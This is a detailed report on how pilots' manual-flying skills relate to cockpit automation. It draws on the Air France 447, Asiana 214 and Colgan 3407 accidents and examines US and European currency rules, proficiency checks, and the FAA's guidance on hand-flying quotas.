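The BEA asked EASA to require regular exercises in hand-flying an approach to a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also wanted pilots to practise in every backup control mode and to experience surprise in training. It did not recommend a minimum number of hours of manual flight. Other recommendations concerned the equipment, including how the flight director reappears and how the stall warning goes silent at very low speeds.

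#### The criminal case

A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023. It found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeals court convicted both companies. It called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports. Both companies said they would appeal.

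The conviction makes it harder to treat the crash simply as a failure by two pilots. But it doesn't settle whether those pilots had lost a skill, and the BEA did not set out to assign blame in its investigation.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The pilot flying had disconnected the autopilot himself, although no equipment failure required it, and was wrong about what the autothrottle would do next.

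The pilot was an experienced Airbus captain learning to fly the 777 under an instructor. The aircraft was too high on the approach, so he selected flight level change mode, expecting it to reduce thrust and help him descend. In this mode, the autopilot and autothrottle take the aircraft to the altitude the pilot has set. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb.

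The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then entered hold mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. An investigator told the Flight Safety Foundation that the pilot thought the autothrottle would resume controlling speed. He also relied on a feature that can switch the autothrottle on automatically if the aircraft gets too slow, but this feature does not work in hold mode.

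The crew could have restored automatic speed control by switching off both flight directors at the same time. According to *Asiana 214*, from the aviation news outlet AIN, they never had both off at once. Turning off only the pilot's flight director removed the guidance on his display but did not reset the autothrottle.

As the aircraft slowed, neither pilot was watching the airspeed closely enough. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the instructor called out the speed and added thrust, but it was too late for the aircraft to climb away. The NTSB listed the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control and the inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the causes. It also criticised how Boeing's documentation described these systems.

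#### Which kind of manual flight would have helped

More hand flying could plausibly have prevented this accident. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB. The pilot's only previous practice at visual approaches in the 777 without the radio beam that guides the descent was in a simulator, and he felt stressed about doing one for real. Regular practice at setting both pitch and thrust might have taught him to check his speed whenever he moved the thrust levers.

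Practice with the autothrottle on would have been less useful because it would have trained him to steer by hand while expecting the autothrottle to hold his speed, as he mistakenly did at San Francisco. He was already controlling pitch by hand there as the speed fell, so those last moments would count as manual flight under the FAA's broad definition.

In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to provide for more manual flight in training and on passenger flights. The NTSB set no number of hours and did not say whether the autothrottle should be off. It also asked the airline to tell 777 pilots to switch off both flight directors if they disconnect the autopilot on a visual approach and are not following flight director guidance.

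The NTSB also asked the FAA for better training on how the 777's autothrottle changes modes, and for a demonstration of when it does not protect against low speed. Such training would address the pilot's misunderstanding more directly than an instruction to fly by hand. But a pilot who understood the modes could still have failed to look at the airspeed, so neither remedy would be complete.

### Colgan 3407

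Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The aircraft, a Bombardier Q400 twin-engine turboprop, had an autopilot but no autothrottle. Its pilots therefore had to set the thrust by hand on every flight, yet this crew also let the speed fall too low.

According to the NTSB's 2010 accident report, the autopilot was holding altitude as the crew prepared to land. They had reduced power and lowered the landing gear, and neither pilot noticed how quickly the aircraft was slowing. At 131 knots the stick shaker activated to warn of an approaching stall, and the autopilot disconnected.

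The captain should have lowered the nose and applied full power. Instead, he increased power to only about three quarters and pulled the control column back with a force of 37 pounds. This raised the nose and caused the stall the warning was meant to prevent. A device called a stick pusher then moved the column forward to lower the nose, but the captain pulled against it. The first officer retracted the flaps without being asked, which made recovery harder.

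The stall was still avoidable when the stick shaker, the stall warning, began. The crew had left a switch in its setting for icy conditions, which made the warning activate at a speed about 15 knots higher than it would have without ice. But they had chosen a landing speed for an ice-free aircraft, so they could trigger the warning while flying at a speed they considered normal. This misunderstanding of a warning system had little to do with the autopilot.

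The NTSB thought the captain's reaction was more consistent with startle and confusion than with his training. It also criticised the training, which had covered the approach to a stall but not recovery from a full stall. Colgan's simulator sessions had not shown the pilots what a stick pusher feels like. The captain may therefore have forgotten part of the correct response and never practised another part.

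Routine hand flying would probably not have taught the pilot how to respond to a stall, since normal flights do not include stalls. It might have improved his monitoring of airspeed, but he already controlled the thrust by hand. Flying by hand during that approach might have helped. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude. A pilot doing the same by hand would normally have had to pull back on the column or adjust the trim, and might have noticed the loss of speed.

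The A330 in alternate law would not have given its pilots that cue because, as the BEA pointed out, it can slow towards a stall without the pilot moving the sidestick. The benefit of manual control therefore depends on the aircraft as well as the pilot's skill.

In response to the Colgan crash, the NTSB recommended that pilots train in full stalls they do not expect, including stalls in which the autopilot disconnects, and that they experience a stick pusher in the simulator. These recommendations specify situations that pilots must learn to handle and that a quota of routine hand flying would leave out.

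### The 2013 working group's findings

*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) covers more events than the three well-known accidents, which can't show how common these failures are. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which the FAA and the aviation industry set up, based it on 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports from pilots and others, and observations of more than 9,000 flights.

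The group found weaknesses in manual flying, including in how pilots recover from stalls, control the aircraft after the automation disconnects, and manage its speed and height. It also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene. But it said those systems had contributed greatly to safety over many years.

The most widely repeated numbers come from a 2011 Associated Press report on a draft, which said pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automatic controls in more than 60 percent of the accidents and 30 percent of the major incidents. These percentages combine two problems, so they don't mean that weak hand flying featured in 60 percent of accidents. Air France 447 and Asiana 214 would both count, although they call for different remedies.

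The percentages also describe events that the group chose for their relevance to automation and control of the flight path, so they are of little use for estimating how often pilots make such errors on ordinary flights. The voluntary reports can't provide that rate either, because many pilots who make an error never report it. Observations from ordinary flights are a better basis for estimating it, but observers seldom see an emergency, and pilots may fly more carefully when observed.

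### Automation's net effect on safety

Airliners have become much safer as automation has increased. Airbus publishes regular statistics that divide jets into four generations, from the early jets of the 1950s to aircraft such as the A330, whose computers help keep them within safe limits. The rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen with each generation, and the rate for the newest is less than a tenth of the rate for the first.

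Automation can make flying safer overall even if it makes pilots worse at taking over. In an invented example, pilots of an older aircraft face 100 dangerous situations in every million flights and mishandle 1 percent of them, causing one accident. If automation reduces the number of situations to five but pilots become less skilled and mishandle 10 percent, the accident rate halves to one in every two million flights.

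Automation accounts for only part of the decline in accidents. Engines, weather information, air traffic control and training also improved, and aircraft gained systems that warn of high ground and other traffic. Newer aircraft may also belong to airlines with more money for maintenance and training. Comparing generations of aircraft therefore can't show how much automation itself improved safety.

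The trend is a strong reason not to remove automation from passenger flights just to preserve pilots' skills. But it doesn't show that pilots practise enough, because newer aircraft might have been safer still with better-prepared crews. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that automation had made aviation safer but that the crew of Asiana 214 had relied on it too much, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported.

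### Why accidents give no rate of skill loss

Accident investigators can't measure how quickly a skill fades, because they usually have only one performance, under extreme stress, and a record of earlier tests that measured something else. They also can't separate the effect of lost practice from the effects of fatigue, confusing displays or poor teamwork merely by listing them all in the same report.

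Investigators also see mostly the crews who failed. If 100 crews take over after a similar fault and one crashes, that crash alone might suggest that pilots can no longer fly by hand, although 99 crews managed it. The 13 incidents that the BEA compared with Air France 447 help correct this bias, but they are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Even if one crew in five lost control in such events, a sample of 13 would have about a 5 percent chance of including no loss of control.

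The BEA studied the 13 events for which it had crew reports and flight data and had to leave out several others, so the 13 are not a random sample. It also found that crews' reports often did not show how serious an incident had been. To learn whether practice helped crews recover, investigators would need to identify the crews who recovered as well as those who crashed, and find out how recently each pilot had practised the skill the emergency required.

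## Recent-experience limits and proficiency checks for pilots

Regulators have set time limits for pilots, although nobody has measured how quickly airline pilots lose their skills. They use two kinds of binding threshold. Recent-experience limits count the tasks a pilot has done lately, and proficiency standards test performance. The main US recent-experience limits for instrument and airline flying do not require pilots to do the counted tasks by hand. That requirement appears in the rules on training and testing.

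### The six-month limit on instrument flying

A pilot in cloud can't see the horizon and has to control the aircraft by its instruments. *Recent flight experience*, a US federal regulation in the eCFR, requires private pilots to have recent practice before they do this as pilot in command. Within the six calendar months before the month of the flight, the pilot must have logged six instrument approaches, as well as holding procedures and intercepting and tracking courses with electronic navigation systems. Practice in simulators and approved training devices counts. Airline captains are exempt when flying for their airline if they meet the airline rules instead.

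Suppose a pilot completes all these tasks on 10 January and then does no more instrument flying.

| Period | What the pilot may do |
|---|---|
| 10 January to 31 July | Fly on instruments as pilot in command |
| 1 August to 31 January | Regain the privilege by completing the missing tasks |
| From 1 February | Regain it only by passing an instrument proficiency check |

The rule counts whole months, so January is one of the six preceding months for a flight in July but not for a flight in August. A pilot who flew the approaches on 1 January and one who flew them on 31 January would both lose the privilege on 1 August, the first after seven months without practice and the second after six.

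The pilot in the example could also go more than a year without instrument flying and then return to it without a test. On 31 January of the second year, the pilot could fly six approaches in clear weather, wearing a device that blocks the view outside while a second pilot watches for traffic. After also completing the holding and tracking tasks, the pilot could legally fly into cloud the next day. If the pilot did the tasks one day later, a check would be required.

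### Whether the autopilot may fly the counted tasks

The same US regulation requires a pilot who wants to carry passengers to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days as the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Its requirement for instrument approaches does not include this wording.

The FAA's 2015 notice *Logging Instrument Approach Procedures (IAP)* sets conditions for counting an approach toward the recent-experience requirement. The pilot must fly using only the instruments and follow each required segment down to the minimum altitude, unless the aircraft comes out of cloud on the final segment. The conditions don't rule out the autopilot, so a pilot may use it for all six required approaches.

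According to guidance that the FAA quoted in reply to an enquiry, an instructor may count approaches that a student flies in real instrument conditions. An instructor can therefore stay qualified to fly in cloud by supervising students' approaches, without handling the controls. The FAA does not let an instructor count a student's landings, because the instructor was not the sole manipulator of the controls.

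The meaning of "sole manipulator" is unclear when a pilot uses autopilot. FAA's *Legal Interpretation on the Application of 14 CFR §§ 61.51* allows pilots to log time on autopilot as time manipulating the controls, because the FAA's lawyers regard managing the autopilot as equivalent to manipulating the controls. The interpretation concerns logging flight hours, so it does not settle whether an automatic landing would count towards the 90-day limit.

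The 2015 notice also lets a pilot count an approach without flying the missed approach, one of the tasks most likely to expose a weak pilot. The FAA encourages pilots to practise it but does not require them to. In the 747 experiment by Casner and colleagues, experienced pilots flying without a flight director had the most trouble holding their speed during the missed approach.

The rule for night vision goggles comes much closer to a limit on dependence. To use goggles while carrying passengers, a pilot must have completed several tasks in the two calendar months before the month of the flight. These include switching three times, as sole manipulator of the controls, from flight with the goggles to flight without them and back. Without passengers, the period is four months, and a pilot who misses it can pass a proficiency check instead. A similar rule for instrument flying could require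 pilots to disconnect the autopilot partway through an approach and continue by hand.

### The 90-day limit for airline pilots

The airline minimum of three takeoffs and three landings in 90 days applies to each required pilot and each type of aircraft. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* does not say the pilot must make them by hand, whereas the equivalent rule for captains of charter and commuter flights, eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, uses the phrase "sole manipulator". The difference may be small in practice, since airline pilots usually take off and land by hand. But they can meet the minimum with a few minutes of hand flying every three months.

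One landing every 30 days is enough to meet the recent-experience requirement. The pilot flying Air France 447 had that recent record, but a regulator could not have judged from it whether he could handle the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

The procedure for a lapsed airline pilot is more demanding. A check pilot supervises three takeoffs and landings, in the aircraft or a simulator. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an approach to the lowest minimum height approved for the airline. The check pilot must certify that the person is proficient and may ask for more manoeuvres. At an airline approved for landings in very poor visibility, though, the autopilot may normally fly the low approach, so the procedure isn't purely a test of hand flying.

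European Union rules similarly require commercial pilots, and private pilots carrying passengers, to have made three takeoffs, approaches and landings in the previous 90 days. The rules have no equivalent of the six-approach rule, but an aeroplane pilot's instrument rating lasts only one year, and the pilot normally renews it by passing a proficiency check. Under the traditional European system, airline pilots also take a check with their employer every six months. For private instrument flying, Europe therefore relies more on testing than the United States, where a pilot who keeps logging approaches may never need another instrument check.

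### What an instrument check requires

US pilots who let their instrument privilege lapse for too long face a clearer demand for unaided skill than those who keep it current. The FAA's instrument test standard, which Gleim Aviation reprints, lists the tasks for their proficiency check, including holding, recovery from unusual attitudes, several kinds of approach, and an approach without the main flight instruments. The regulation on recent experience refers to this standard, so an examiner can't treat it as mere advice.

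A pilot must fly at least two nonprecision approaches, which lack approved vertical guidance. The pilot must fly one without the autopilot or headings from a controller, but may follow the flight director. Another must be flown using backup instruments or a partly failed display. Before the final part of an approach, the pilot must hold altitude within 100 feet. The threshold for an altitude error in the 747 experiment was 300 feet.

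Pilots may use the autopilot for much of the rest of the test. In *It's not cheating!* (2026), published by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the examiner Catherine Cavagnaro describes a candidate for a first instrument rating who sheepishly asked whether he could switch it on. She said yes, because a pilot flying alone has a heavy workload and she wants candidates to show that they can use the equipment well. She also tells them to expect a simulated autopilot failure. This is a reasonable argument against banning automation from tests, since a pilot who can fly only by hand would also be unprepared for ordinary flying.

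US charter rules permit some captains to fly with an autopilot in place of a second pilot. Under eCFR's *Pilot in command*, captains who use this permission must first show, in a regular instrument check, that they can conduct instrument operations competently both with the autopilot and without it.

### Manoeuvres that airline pilots must fly by hand

Section 121.423 of the US regulations requires airline pilots to train for situations outside normal flight. According to eCFR's *Pilots*, they must use a full flight simulator of at least Level C, the second-highest grade. The table shows the longest each pilot can go before repeating the training.

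| Training | Interval | Does the rule say "manually controlled"? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow flight | 24 months | Yes |
| Loss of reliable airspeed | 24 months | Yes |
| Instrument departure and arrival | 24 months | Yes |
| Recovery from an upset, such as an extreme bank or pitch | 24 months | No |
| Recovery from a full stall and, if fitted, stick pusher activation | 24 months | No |
| Recovery from a bounced landing | 36 months | No |

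In its 2022 circular on managing the flight path, the FAA treats all of these as manual manoeuvres, including those that the regulation doesn't describe as manual.

The listed exercises closely match the training gaps in the 2009 accidents. The Air France crew had never trained to handle unreliable airspeed by hand at high altitude, and the Colgan captain had no simulator experience of a stick pusher. But the section does not specify an altitude for any of the exercises, or whether the flight director must be off during the departure and arrival. Pilots could therefore meet the requirement while following the flight director's bars along a stored route.

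For most of these exercises, the pilot must complete the training "satisfactorily", with an instructor's help where necessary. The stall exercise, for example, is "instructor-guided". Departures and arrivals are also part of the proficiency check, in which an examiner judges the pilot's performance. An airline short of simulators can ask the FAA to approve another method for up to 12 months at a time, if it shows how pilots would still learn the same things.

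### Ten years from the accidents to the requirement

The FAA proposed an overhaul of airline training in January 2009, a month before the Colgan crash. After that accident and the crash of Air France 447, the US Congress passed a law in August 2010 requiring the agency to mandate training in stalls and upsets and to finish the wider training rule by October 2011.

The FAA missed that deadline by two years. It published *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* on 12 November 2013 and gave airlines until March 2019, ten years after the Colgan crash, to comply with the new section.

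Some of this time was spent on equipment. Many simulators could not reproduce a full stall realistically and might have taught pilots the wrong response. The FAA did not publish new simulator standards until 2016. Its instructions on the new training were also late. In January 2016, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no date for completing them, and that airlines and inspectors were unsure what they had to change.

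Airlines could start the training early or wait until the legal date, so that date doesn't show when each pilot first received it. The history suggests that a regulator who wants people to practise without a machine may first have to make sure they have a safe, realistic place to do it.

### Familiar tests and switched-on autopilots

Pilots can get better at a test without improving at the skill it is supposed to measure. The FAA cites the hand-flown approach with one engine shut down as an overly familiar exercise. It suggests that airlines add scenarios pilots don't expect, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

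That exercise would make pilots plan their own descent as well as steer. The FAA says accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual flying errors in abnormal situations, and that these errors are related to weak cognitive skills. A pilot who has rehearsed an engine-out approach many times has little left to work out.

According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, researchers in a 2013 NASA study tested pilots on abnormal events, first in the predictable form common in airline training and then in less predictable conditions. They concluded that what pilots practise in training may not carry over well to real flights. This is a problem for any proficiency standard, because examiners need tests similar enough to compare pilots fairly, and pilots soon learn what to expect from such tests.

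Pilots have also been able to use automation during proficiency checks. The Inspector General's auditors found that the FAA's requirements for takeoffs, landings and abnormal events allowed various levels of automation. A pilot authorised to conduct evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of an error while being graded.

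This is one examiner's impression, and the auditors did not count how often it happened. They also finished before the 2013 training rule took effect, and that rule closed part of the gap by adding hand-flown departures and arrivals. Still, the pilots' behaviour is unsurprising, because a sensible candidate will use an autopilot if the test rewards accuracy and permits one. To test unaided skill, an examiner has to specify which systems must be off and for how long.

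Every 24 months, private pilots have a flight review, which is a looser form of assessment. It includes at least an hour of flying with an instructor, who chooses most of the exercises. The FAA's *Currency Requirements and Guidance for the Flight Review and Instrument Proficiency Check* (2024) advises instructors to include manual control if the aircraft has automation, and to simulate failures, for example by disconnecting the autopilot on an approach. This advice is not binding, so two pilots with the same equipment could have very different reviews. An instructor can withhold approval until the pilot improves, but the regulations do not provide for failing a review.

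### Evidence-based training in Europe

Evidence-based training is meant to stop airline pilots from rehearsing the same few failures. ICAO published a manual on it in 2013, and EU rules adopted in 2020 let airlines with approval use it in place of the traditional checks. Its designers used data from accidents, incidents, ordinary flights and training to decide what pilots should practise and how often.

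The programme runs over three years and divides simulator sessions into modules, usually two a year. Each module has three parts:

1. **Evaluation.** The crew flies a realistic scenario while an instructor assesses how they perform.
2. **Manoeuvres training.** Pilots practise demanding handling tasks until they are proficient.
3. **Scenario-based training.** They deal with developing situations that call for judgment and teamwork as well as handling.

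Instructors grade pilots on a set of competencies, with separate ones for controlling the flight path by hand and through automation, so a pilot can't hide weak manual flying behind skilful use of the autopilot. For modern jets, manual control belongs in every training module, whereas rarer problems may come up only once in three years. A pilot on the usual schedule therefore practises it about every six months, while section 121.423 allows up to 24 months between sessions. American airline pilots also fly by hand in other training and checks, so this comparison somewhat understates how often they practise.

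This approach deals with familiarity better than a fixed list does, because airlines vary the scenarios. Instructors still have to judge what a poor landing or a late correction indicates about a pilot's general skill, and two instructors may disagree.

### The limits that regulators relaxed in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic kept many pilots from flying and closed some of the simulators they needed. Regulators relaxed the limits so that airlines could keep operating. A temporary FAA rule of April 2020 let certain pilots count instrument tasks from the previous nine months instead of six, subject to conditions. The FAA also temporarily relaxed the 90-day landing limit for airlines. In Europe, national authorities extended the validity of many ratings and checks, at first usually by four months.

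The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, reported a sharp rise in unstable approaches over the same period. An approach is unstable when an aircraft close to landing is not at the right speed, on the right path or in the right configuration. Reuters reported in late 2020 that the rate had risen from about 13 or 14 per 1,000 flights to more than 35 per 1,000 in May.

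Lack of practice is one plausible cause. Another is that traffic had collapsed, so controllers could offer crews more direct routes to the runway. A shorter route leaves less distance to descend and slow down, so even a well-practised crew may arrive too high and too fast. Crews were also coping with unfamiliar schedules and worries about their health and jobs.

The published rates combined all these pilots, including those who had flown enough to meet the normal limits, so the rates don't measure how much risk the exemptions added. Airlines could estimate this better by comparing approaches on the same routes by time since each pilot's last landing. They would still have to account for the possibility that they had kept their most experienced pilots flying.

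### How the periods were chosen

Three landings in 90 days is the basic requirement for a private pilot in a two-seat aircraft, a charter captain and the crew of a Boeing 777. These pilots differ greatly in experience, and so do their aircraft. Measurements of skill loss would be unlikely to give the same period for all of them, which suggests that regulators did not derive the 90 days that way.

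The current airline rule derives from a version the FAA published in 1978, before the flight management computer became standard in airliners. The FAA has since changed the rule to reflect better simulators, but the requirement is still a number of landings, which suited a time when pilots flew by hand more.

Other periods fit the research no better. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues found significant forgetting of instrument procedures after four months, but a US instrument pilot can go almost seven months without practice. An airline pilot can wait two years before repeating the exercise on unreliable airspeed, although diagnosing a false reading is a cognitive skill, and cognitive skills seem to fade faster. The participants in the experiment were new to the task, so the results don't prove that these periods are too long for experienced pilots, but they do make it hard to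 present the periods as based on science.

Evidence shaped the content of section 121.423 more than its timing. Investigators had shown that crews mishandled stalls and false airspeed readings, which was a good reason to train for them, but these findings did not show whether to repeat the training after 12, 24 or 36 months. When the DOT Office of Inspector General recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual training, the FAA pointed to the 2013 rule. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it determined that the new requirements would be enough.

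Regulators also have to consider what airlines can manage. Simulator time is scarce, and each extra session takes pilots away from passenger flights. A limit set in whole months is easy to schedule around, and an inspector can use a logbook to check that a pilot has met it.

A conventional limit can still be useful. Regulators don't need a precise forgetting curve to justify requiring a pilot who hasn't landed an aircraft for a year to practice before carrying passengers. For pilots nearer the limit, the FAA advises treating the 90-day rule as a minimum and adjusting it for experience and conditions. For example, a pilot who has landed only on long runways in light winds should consider more practice before carrying passengers to a short runway on a windy day.

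## Guidance to fly by hand and the case against quotas

Binding US rules require some hand flying in the simulator but very little on ordinary flights, where the FAA relies on encouragement. Since 2013 it has urged airlines to let pilots practise, and since 2017 it has advised them not to set quotas without scientific evidence. The agency has never shown that quotas do harm, and it has gathered little data on whether encouragement works.

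### What the FAA asks of airlines

The FAA issued *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert, after an analysis of flights, incidents and accidents found an increase in manual handling errors. The agency encouraged airlines to find opportunities for hand flying, such as periods of low workload outside the airspace where crews must use the autopilot to hold altitude. It also wanted pilots to know when to leave the automation on. It warned that pilots on flights with relief crews may get little practice. The agency did not specify how much practice pilots should get or which systems should be off.

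In a second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the agency was more specific. It advised airlines to:

- encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand "at least periodically", and potentially entire flights where that is practical and allowed
- let them practise with every approved combination of autopilot, autothrottle and flight director, including all three off
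- state clearly that the captain decides, case by case, when hand flying is appropriate.

When deciding whether to fly by hand, the captain should consider the weather, terrain, time of day, traffic, air traffic control procedures, the condition of the aircraft, and the crew's experience and fitness. The FAA advised airlines against blanket rules that override this judgment, such as never flying by hand at night or always doing so in clear daylight. The closest it came to specifying a frequency was "at least periodically," which an airline could read as once a week or once a year.

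The FAA repeated most of this in its 2022 circular on managing the flight path and warned that policies requiring too much automation may erode skills. It also advised airlines to give relief pilots regular time at the controls and to plan how pilots regain proficiency after an absence. The FAA wrote that pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for a whole flight, but it did not specify how much practice they need to maintain that ability.

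### Where the advice against quotas came from

The FAA warned against quotas such as ten hours a month in both the 2017 alert and the 2022 circular. The advice came from a committee on airline training that the FAA set up in 2014 with industry representatives. In August 2016, the committee unanimously adopted a recommendation, set out in the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations*, to avoid quotas "unless based on scientific evidence". The committee's working group said it knew of no evidence for a specific target and that the topic "should be revisited" if any appeared.

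The FAA kept the advice but left out that explanation. In 2022 it also changed "scientific evidence" to "validated scientific evidence", without defining "validated". The committee meant only that nobody could justify a particular number, but someone who read just the FAA's version might conclude that researchers had tried quotas and found them harmful.

The advice is also limited to airlines' policies for ordinary flights, so an airline could require any amount of hand flying in the simulator without going against it. Because the advice isn't binding, an airline may set a quota for ordinary flights too, and some may already have one. IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) presents a survey of 5,650 airline pilots, some of whom, when asked about their airlines' policies, replied that they flew an approach on raw data at least once a month.

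The FAA holds quotas to a higher standard of evidence than its own rules. Nobody has shown scientifically that three landings in 90 days is the right minimum, yet the law requires it. One defence is that airline pilots have to land anyway, so the requirement changes few flights, whereas a quota would add hand flying with passengers on board. That is a good reason to be careful about a large quota, but a weaker reason to reject a small one.

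Ten hours of hand flying a month would be a very large quota for some pilots. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. To reach ten hours, they would have to fly by hand for about three hours per landing, mostly at altitudes where they must use the autopilot. The short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6 landings, would need about 36 minutes per landing, which is demanding but sometimes possible. A quota of one raw-data approach a month would suit both groups better, and it would specify the kind of practice as well as the amount.

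### The case for leaving it to the captain

Hand flying takes up attention that a crew may need for something else. In IATA's survey, 82 percent of pilots who answered the question said it affected coordination between the two pilots. Many commented that it increased the workload, especially for the monitoring pilot. In a storm, in heavy traffic or at the end of a long night, the autopilot leaves both pilots freer to think. The person who writes a monthly quota can't see those conditions as a captain can.

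A quota could also create bad incentives. A pilot two hours short on the last day of the month would have a reason to switch off the autopilot in unsuitable weather. Another might collect easy hours by following the flight director in calm air.

Practice on passenger flights may also have measurable drawbacks. FlightGlobal described a dispute in which Europeans opposed it because flight data showed more unstable and missed approaches at airlines that allowed it, while Americans favoured it when conditions were safe. The pilots in IATA's survey mostly blamed their unstable approaches on factors other than manual flying, such as late instructions from controllers and poor planning. But they were answering from memory, and one said he had no unstable approaches from manual flying because his airline never practised it, so recorded flight data are better evidence on this point.

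An unstable approach need not end badly, since the crew can climb away and try again. Still, supporters of hand-flying practice have to show that better handling in rare emergencies outweighs more frequent small errors.

### When the suitable moment never comes

Letting pilots decide when to fly by hand gives them practice only if suitable moments arise and they use them. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that one airline told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This policy sounds much like the FAA's advice, but the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

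Pilots can reach the same result on their own. In IATA's survey, about 4,300 pilots described when they would avoid flying by hand. They mentioned bad weather 1,620 times, poor visibility 1,417 times, traffic 700 times and fatigue 567 times. Each is a sensible reason to wait, but a pilot who mostly flies at night into busy airports may always have a reason to wait.

Some pilots also avoid flying by hand for reasons that have little to do with safety on the day. Thirty-seven percent of those who answered said they had been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot at some point. Besides fatigue and weather, their reasons included company policy, lack of confidence and fear of punishment if the flight data showed a deviation. One wrote that his airline's manuals seemed to encourage manual flying while its safety culture discouraged it. IATA notes that some airlines require as much automation as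 possible partly to increase efficiency, so a pilot who practises manual flying may be working against the company's commercial interests.

IATA asked pilots to rank eight possible causes of declining manual skill. Of those who ranked airline policies favouring automation, about 35 percent put them first, a higher share than for any other cause. Lack of practice came next, with 23 percent. The published table gives the first figure as 5.25 percent, but the number of pilots beside it is 1,129 of about 3,200, so the first digit is missing.

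First officers may need the captain's agreement as well as good conditions to fly by hand. Some told IATA that captains were uncomfortable with hand flying or might criticise it. According to Halldale, respondents to a later survey of airlines said that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. If so, leaving hand flying to pilots' discretion means that those who most need to build the skill get the least practice.

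A small minimum could change that default without forcing a captain to fly by hand on any particular day. A pilot required to fly one raw-data approach a month could wait for a quiet, clear morning, and could make up a missed month in the simulator. Most of the objection about weather and traffic would no longer apply, because the captain would still choose the flight. This argument doesn't show that one approach a month is enough to keep the skill.

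However, at an airline that punishes deviations, requiring a minimum amount of manual flying could leave pilots worse off, because they would be penalised for errors they made while practising. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from ICAO's regional safety group for the Americas, recommends that airlines accept more variation in the flight data of practising crews until those crews improve. IATA also recommends that airlines monitor manual flying without punishing pilots. An airline would be wise to stop punishing deviations before it sets a minimum.

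### Europe's bulletins and pilots' reports

EASA has also relied on encouragement, but in weaker terms. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to "consider incorporating emphasis" on manual flight in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It found that European policies ranged from using full automation except during takeoff and landing to disconnecting it whenever possible below a certain altitude. It asked airlines to describe the conditions for manual flying in their manuals, agree them with their national authority, and then monitor flight data to see whether practice was producing more or larger deviations.

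EASA revised the bulletin in June 2025. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) observes that the FAA's circular suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight in normal operations. EASA wanted airlines to carefully assess the conditions under which pilots practise on commercial flights. It also decided that the problem did not currently warrant a safety directive, which would have been mandatory. The revised text no longer mentions agreeing the conditions with the national authority. Neither version sets a quota or advises against one.

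Pilots in Europe seem to have as much freedom to fly by hand as pilots elsewhere, despite EASA's caution. In IATA's survey, 57 percent of those based in Europe said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without any limitations, compared with 55 percent in North America, 29 percent in Asia Pacific and 13 percent in the Middle East and North Africa. The word "limitations" may have confused some pilots, since nearly every airline has at least the aircraft manufacturer's limits. But regional differences this large probably reflect real differences in policy.

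International rules might eventually narrow these differences. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General surveyed foreign aviation authorities and found that their requirements on the use of automation varied. It also reported that the FAA was leading an international group to develop new standards and guidance on automation use.

### Whether encouragement worked

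The Inspector General's auditors made the first independent check on the FAA's approach between March 2014 and November 2015. They visited nine airlines, selected at random from 81, and found that two still discouraged manual flying in normal conditions more than a year after the first alert. Nine airlines are too few for a reliable national estimate, since the result is consistent with about 3 to 60 percent of US airlines discouraging it.

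The auditors' findings about the FAA do not depend on the size of the sample. The agency had not determined whether its alert had led to more hand flying, and it had given its inspectors no guidance on judging whether pilots had enough opportunities to practise. Neither the agency nor most of the nine airlines had done the analysis needed to check the estimate that pilots use automation 90 percent of the time.

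Training did not clearly make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying. One airline encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator.

#### How the FAA answered the auditors

One of the Inspector General's two recommendations was that the FAA develop metrics for training and evaluating pilots in monitoring, which means watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot's actions. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned this skill. The FAA refused to base training on metrics and offered instead to define pilots' monitoring duties by the end of January 2017. The auditors replied that airlines also needed measurable tasks to tell whether pilots were proficient.

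The FAA accepted the other recommendation, for standards on manual training, but offered only its 2013 training rule in response. Both recommendations remained unresolved when the Inspector General published the audit in January 2016.

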